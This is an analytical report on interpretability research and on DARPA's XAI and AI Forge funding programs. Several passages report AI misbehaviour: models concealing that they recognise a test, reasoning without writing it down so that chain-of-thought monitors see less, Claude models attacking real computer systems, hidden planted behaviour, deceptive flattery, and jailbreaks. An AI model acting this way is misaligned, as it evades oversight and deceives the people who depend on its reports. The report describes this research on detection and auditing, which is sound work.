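The effect of an activation *h* is P(Seattle, with noise and *h* restored) − P(Seattle, with noise). Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last word or word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect came from the feedforward parts of the middle layers, which process each position separately, rather than from the attention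 parts, which move information between positions.

The researchers then altered one of those middle layers so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 edits, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining of one layer scored 99.6%, so the score alone is weak evidence for the theory. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can override a fact, but the model may not have stored the fact there. Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle layers could hold it equally well.

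The connection to the earlier work is well documented. Bau was a joint lead author of the paper, and its editing technique adapted one that Bau and others had published for image networks in 2020. Both projects also put their code and data online, including the labelled pictures for Network Dissection and an interactive notebook for editing facts. This does not show that the work on language models needed DARPA's earlier money, since Bau's group had other funders from the beginning.

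### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Company laboratories were also studying neurons, and some started earlier. The short history of the subject in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists Bau's 2017 paper alongside work from Google in 2012 and 2017 and from OpenAI in 2017. The field would very probably still exist if DARPA had never run its program.

The company researchers soon found a problem neuron in a Google image network, which responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" and looked for a better one.

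Its solution was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very long list. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d*ᵢ is the pattern of activations for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every feature used, with a weight set by *λ*, so that only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing, such as legal language or a particular city. The formula doesn't require this, though, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against.

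### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore tested whether the features were useful for a job people already wanted done. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, with different jailbreaks and sources of text.

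The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one feature could not fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The most worrying result was that a linear probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so anyone studying only its features would have missed it.

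The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws in data. Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to improving sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained failures. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to problems where it could measure progress. One experiment on harmful requests would not justify this change on its own, but the team also cited disappointing results from other groups on other tasks.

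Readable features can also be produced by the method itself, rather than by anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It cites research in which sparse autoencoders, attributions and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same fault in some heat maps in 2018. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Both would be sensible conditions for any grant.

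### Back to single neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a language model's calculation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. If so, researchers can often skip the autoencoder and the errors it adds.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped make the original case for superposition, now thinks it was a misreading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata attributes the misreading to flaws in the old image network's design and weak tools for studying it. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret when it had newer design features but the same size and training data.

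For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, and so does the definition of a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one concept growing branches, but a stricter judge might count two or three. Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on such choices and warns against relying on it too much.

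Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran firmer tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject.

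The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person would have to read a great many labels to follow one prediction in a large model.

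*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study supported by Anthropic's fellowship program, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the shared output makes the neuron easier to interpret than its inputs alone suggest. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

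Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and DeepMind had found the same for autoencoder features. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. A simple classifier is still usually the better choice for a developer who knows what to look for and has examples of it, but neurons are more promising when nobody knows what the problem is.

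### Checking a model before release

Anthropic already uses this kind of research on models it is about to release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns the model's activations into a written description. The second reconstructs the activations from that description alone, and training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

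During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Auditors need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

In 2016, DARPA suggested training a second network to explain the first. Anthropic's version adds a check, since a description that omitted everything important would produce a poor reconstruction. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the second copy might recover the right numbers from a partly false description. The researchers therefore confirmed their main audit findings with independent methods.

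This is clearly step 3 on the adoption scale, because an identifiable team used the tool to check a model it later released. Step 5 would require evidence that such audits lead to better release decisions. Very different from the users DARPA had in mind, these users are specialists inside the company that built the model, with full access to it and time to test what they find. The company also employs the researchers, so it can use their methods without a separate handover.

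According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team has moved much of its effort from fully understanding models to safety work that should be useful immediately or within about 18 months. That work includes investigating incidents such as Claude models' attacks on real computer systems. A funder who wants complete explanations of how models work can no longer assume that the leading companies will prioritize them.

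### Models' own written reasoning

Many language models work through a problem in text before they answer. This text, known as the chain of thought, is now probably the most widely read explanation of AI behaviour. Reading it requires no special tools, and developers check it for signs of deception or rule-breaking.

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in two ways. It may leave out something that influenced the answer, or it may give a plausible argument for an answer the model reached in a different way. If a model recommends rejecting a loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood but its reasoning discusses only debt, a loan officer could catch the omission by changing the neighbourhood and running the model again.

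Recent models have made omissions a more serious concern. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey puts the Claude result first in arguing for inspecting activations directly, which is what Anthropic's interpretability team does, but OpenAI's finding also supports that argument. Neither result means that the written reasoning is usually false. An incriminating passage is still a good reason to investigate, but an innocent one is less reassuring than it was with earlier models, because a model can now do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

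## AI Forge: the same argument for new money in 2026

In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge, a program that will pay universities to make advanced AI models easier to understand, control and defend against attack. It revives the adoption argument made for the XAI program, which ended five years earlier. DARPA "hypothesizes" that such research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies", while NSF calls the same idea the "principle" behind the program's design. "Hypothesizes" is the better word, because the XAI program left the link between explanation and adoption unproven.

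### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

AI Forge carries out a recommendation in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests advanced AI models. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

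The plan lists the item near three others about adopting AI in general, across government and in the Defense Department. But according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the reason given for the item was the challenge of using unpredictable AI systems in high-stakes national security work. These aims can conflict, because research might confirm that a system is too unpredictable to use.

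Before the plan came out, FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* urged the White House to make these subjects research priorities and suggested a role for DARPA. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed the item and hoped the program would take on work that industry neglects. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was "gutting" NSF while relying on it to deliver the plan.

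In January 2026, representatives of eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's guide for research teams, presents their conclusions as 15 challenges, five each for AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.

### The five interpretability challenges

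The guide calls for "operational interpretability", under which personnel should be able to understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and oversee it effectively. This goes beyond explaining a system in routine conditions.

The first challenge is to find out which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision and how they will behave under stress. DARPA complains that many methods establish only that "this feature mattered". Bau and colleagues tested for causes on a small scale by switching off units in an image network. DARPA wants operators to use knowledge of these mechanisms to predict a model's behaviour in critical missions, which is much harder than explaining one kind of prediction in the laboratory.

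The second is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after many steps, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an AI agent that manages spare parts misreads a message on Monday and orders the wrong engine on Friday. A researcher could rerun the week 100 times with the original message and 100 times with a clearer one. If the agent orders the wrong engine in 60 of the first 100 runs and 10 of the second, the original wording raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points.

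The Charles River team tested its game-playing agent in much the same way. In a long task, however, a researcher doesn't know which step to change. Sometimes two small errors cause a failure only in combination, and a task with 1,000 steps has almost 500,000 pairs of steps. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor systems continuously and keep records that investigators can verify.

The third challenge is to automate explanation, because experts cannot study every model and every use by hand. The software would have to tailor explanations to different users and handle text, images, sound and other sensor data. In the new guide, DARPA warns that automation could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much, so it requires continuous checks on the explanations. This warning is an improvement on DARPA's call for the XAI program ten years earlier, which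 suggested generating stories to "rationalize" a system's behaviour.

The fourth challenge extends the subject to agents that set goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories. An operator needs to know why an agent took a series of actions, not just why a model produced one word. When a monitor detects unusual behaviour, the interpretability tools should produce testable explanations.

The fifth is about how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research when their results are too advanced for the people checking them. DARPA wants evidence that other scientists can trace and reproduce. This is more about checking answers than understanding models, and DARPA later moved it out of the interpretability group.

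### Money and selection

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that it sent to universities on June 1, describes projects that cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards annually. The first round limits each project to $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead but not computing, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform.

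Charles River Analytics and its three partners shared about $2 million a year in the XAI program. An AI Forge team could have nearly as much to spend, but for only one year. AI Forge as a whole may be smaller than the XAI program. If DARPA made five awards a year at the $1.5 million limit, they would cost $7.5 million plus computing, less than half of the $18.8 million that DARPA estimated for the XAI program in 2019. Neither DARPA nor NSF gives a total budget on its program page.

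The selection process works as follows:

1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, passes the abstracts to a Governing Council led by DARPA and NSF.
3. The council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, and then chooses the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and the teams have 12 months to do the work.
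5. The teams demonstrate their results to the council.

Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on it. DARPA wants teams to share their work under permissive open-source licences.

*Frontier AI for National Security*, a presentation by DARPA's program manager for AI Forge (Marge, 2026), shows two boards advising the program, one on national security and one on science. The leading AI companies sit on the scientific board and helped define the challenges, and DARPA offers them the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. This gives the companies a reason to use the results, but also influence over the tests their own models may have to pass. DARPA could reduce this conflict of interest by having people with no stake in the companies'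 products set the final tests.

### Responses, awards and revised challenges

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information and said this showed "urgent, nationwide demand". The number is impressive because universities had only three weeks to respond and could each submit only one response. But the respondents could receive the money, so their interest is evidence that universities want to do the research, not that anyone wants to use it. The request also covered all three subjects. DARPA asked universities to rank them, but its program page gives only the total number of responses, so readers can't tell how many ranked interpretability first.

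The first round had closed to applicants by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. At that time, the company's portal listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA and NSF do not name winners on their program pages. The program is too new for a lack of results to count against it.

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and that autumn GovSignals listed nine in place of the original 15. DARPA had added a fourth group, AI Assurance. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", and the challenge on scientific research moved to AI Assurance. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

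The new interpretability challenges are easier to test than the old ones because evaluators can check whether a tool warned of a failure in time, while people can disagree about whether an explanation is good. But automated explanation no longer has its own challenge, which is where the caution about unfaithful narratives came from. DARPA may have kept that caution elsewhere in the revised guide. It should, because a tool that names the cause of a failure can also give a convincing but wrong one.

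Frequent revision of the challenges suits a fast-moving field, but it makes results harder to compare. A 12-month project will still be running when DARPA revises the challenge it was meant to solve. The XAI program lost its common test problems over several years, and AI Forge could lose its own much faster unless DARPA keeps some tests the same between rounds.

### AI Forge and the XAI program compared

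| | XAI program | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Analysts and test operators | Operators, auditors and others who need different explanations |
| Type of model | Mainly image models and game-playing or simulated agents | Large general-purpose models and agents |
| Access to leading companies' models | Not part of the design, since teams supplied their own models | Cloud access and credits |
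| Evaluation | Experiments on users, with and without explanations | "Mission-relevant benchmarks" and a demonstration to the council |
| Length | Four years | Up to 12 months per project |
| Team leaders | Universities, companies and a research institute | Universities and military academies |
| Route to users | A toolkit at the end | Open-source software, with agencies and AI companies involved from the start |

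The biggest improvement is that researchers will work on the kind of model agencies might use. An explanation method that works on a small game may be useless for a large language model, and a university can rarely afford to train a large model. Marge's presentation also lists "operationally-relevant data" among the program's resources, whereas the XAI teams relied on datasets and simulators.

The type of access will matter, though. Credits normally let a researcher send questions to a model and read its answers. This is enough to study an agent's failures from outside, but anyone looking for causes inside a model needs to see its activations and preferably change them. DARPA promises "access to frontier-scale compute and models" without saying whether companies will give researchers access to the models' internals. If they don't, teams could use models with public weights, but they would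 have to show that their findings also apply to the models that agencies use.

DARPA has learned one lesson about evaluation from the XAI program but may have forgotten another. The program had no separate measure of faithfulness, and its teams used such different tasks that nobody could rank their methods. In its new guide, DARPA asks for testable causal claims, continuous verification and benchmarks based on real missions. These should make it harder to pass off a plausible explanation as a faithful one.

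But the guide's interpretability challenges do not require experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the new tools, which DARPA required of the XAI teams. A benchmark may measure how well a tool works without measuring whether it helps anyone. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 10,000 tasks, and a warning tool catches 18 of the failures but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other tasks. That is about 200 false alarms, so only 18 of about 218 alarms are real. An operator who finds that about 11 out of 12 alarms are false may start to ignore them. Researchers would have to watch operators use the tool to find out whether this happens.

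The short projects make such studies less likely. A team has 12 months to develop and demonstrate a method, and a user study would also require it to recruit people with the right experience and train them to use the method. Oregon State needed several years of experiments to develop its review process for finding an agent's flaws. DARPA could solve this by paying a separate group to test the best tools with users after each round.

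All seven universities that led XAI teams are among AI Forge's 129 participating institutions, so the new program can draw on their experience. The companies from the XAI program, including Kitware, which maintains XAITK-Saliency, can join only as partners, with approval from Riverside Research. A university team will usually have less reason than a software company to keep repairing code after its funding ends. An open-source licence lets others take over the work but provides no funding for it.

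### Who must adopt what?

AI Forge has better connections to possible users than the XAI program had. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. CDAO already pays for XAITK-Saliency. DARPA also asked universities for evidence that their past research had reached users, such as a licence or a place in an established defense program. Involving agencies in choosing the problems was sensible, given GAO's finding that demand is important.

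However, an agency can agree that a problem is important without committing to buy the solution. DARPA's public documents do not name an agency that will use a particular result, and they give no date and no source of funding after the 12 months. Marge's diagram of the program lists "transition targets" only as a general category, without names.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because "AI innovations" could mean two things. An AI company might adopt a university's tool for tracing an AI agent's mistakes. That would be direct evidence that the research was useful, even if the company sold no more AI as a result. Or an agency might adopt an AI system because it trusts the tests that the research made possible. Crediting AI Forge with that adoption would require knowing whether the agency would have bought the system anyway. Federal agencies are under orders to adopt AI more quickly, so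 a count of new systems would probably rise whatever AI Forge did.

A clearer version of the hypothesis would name the user, the tool and the decision. For example, DARPA could predict that CDAO's testers will use a failure-tracing tool on five models within two years, and that using it will change whether or how they approve at least one. A rejected model would count as a success. DARPA's guide is a step in this direction, because its goal is for officials to deploy AI with "justified confidence, backed by evidence", whereas in 2019 DARPA asked only that people "feel confident enough". But the guide still describes success in general terms, as new techniques, shared tools, common standards and a lasting partnership between government and industry.

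### Would companies do this research anyway?

DARPA argues that companies won't solve these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". Marge puts it more strongly: "The market will not solve this organically." Military systems may have to connect to old equipment, meet strict certification rules and act faster than people can supervise them, in situations where a mistake can kill someone. Commercial customers have less need for some of this, so the case for public money is reasonable.

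The argument is weaker for the interpretability challenges than for military needs in general. Any company that sells agents has a strong reason to find out why they fail after a long series of steps, since its customers will want to know. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to check models before release. A funder should therefore ask what each project would do that a company would be unlikely to do itself, such as testing a tool with military operators or publishing faults in several competitors' models.

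AI companies may also neglect research that takes longer to pay off, as the 18-month horizon of much of Anthropic's interpretability work suggests. AI Forge calls its research "foundational" and "forward-looking", but its projects are shorter than 18 months. Unless DARPA renews the most promising ones, it will compete with company laboratories on short-term work and leave the long-term work to others.

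DARPA's claim about commercial payoff also seems to conflict with its prediction that industry will adopt the results. Its answer is that the early research is too risky for companies, but they will invest once universities have shown that it can work. This is plausible, and DARPA could test it by counting how many AI companies spend their own money to continue a project.

### A competition to find hidden deception

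Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has chosen a test that depends much less on adoption. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams on detecting deception by language models, such as flattering users by agreeing too readily or knowingly giving them harmful advice. The blue teams must use interpretability tools to reveal deceptive behaviour they do not know about in advance.

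This blinding matters because a researcher who knows what is wrong with a model can find signs of it almost anywhere. A blue team that knows a model flatters its users might notice a feature that responds to praise and declare the problem explained, even if the model does not use that feature when it flatters. A plausible story is much less useful to a team that doesn't know whether to look for flattery, bad medical advice or something else.

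Some of the models should have nothing hidden in them, so that the organisers can count false positives. A rival team that can only talk to the models would also help, because if it finds just as many problems, the interpretability tools have added little. Schmidt Sciences doesn't mention either condition in its short description. Faults that a red team plants may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, as the Charles River team's planted flaws probably were.

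The competition will produce research papers, which are only step 1 on the adoption scale, and Schmidt Sciences does not promise that it will lead anyone to deploy more AI. But it will be clear if a blue team fails, and AI Forge could use the same method in its own challenges by giving teams recordings of agents that failed, withholding the known causes, and counting how many each team identifies correctly.
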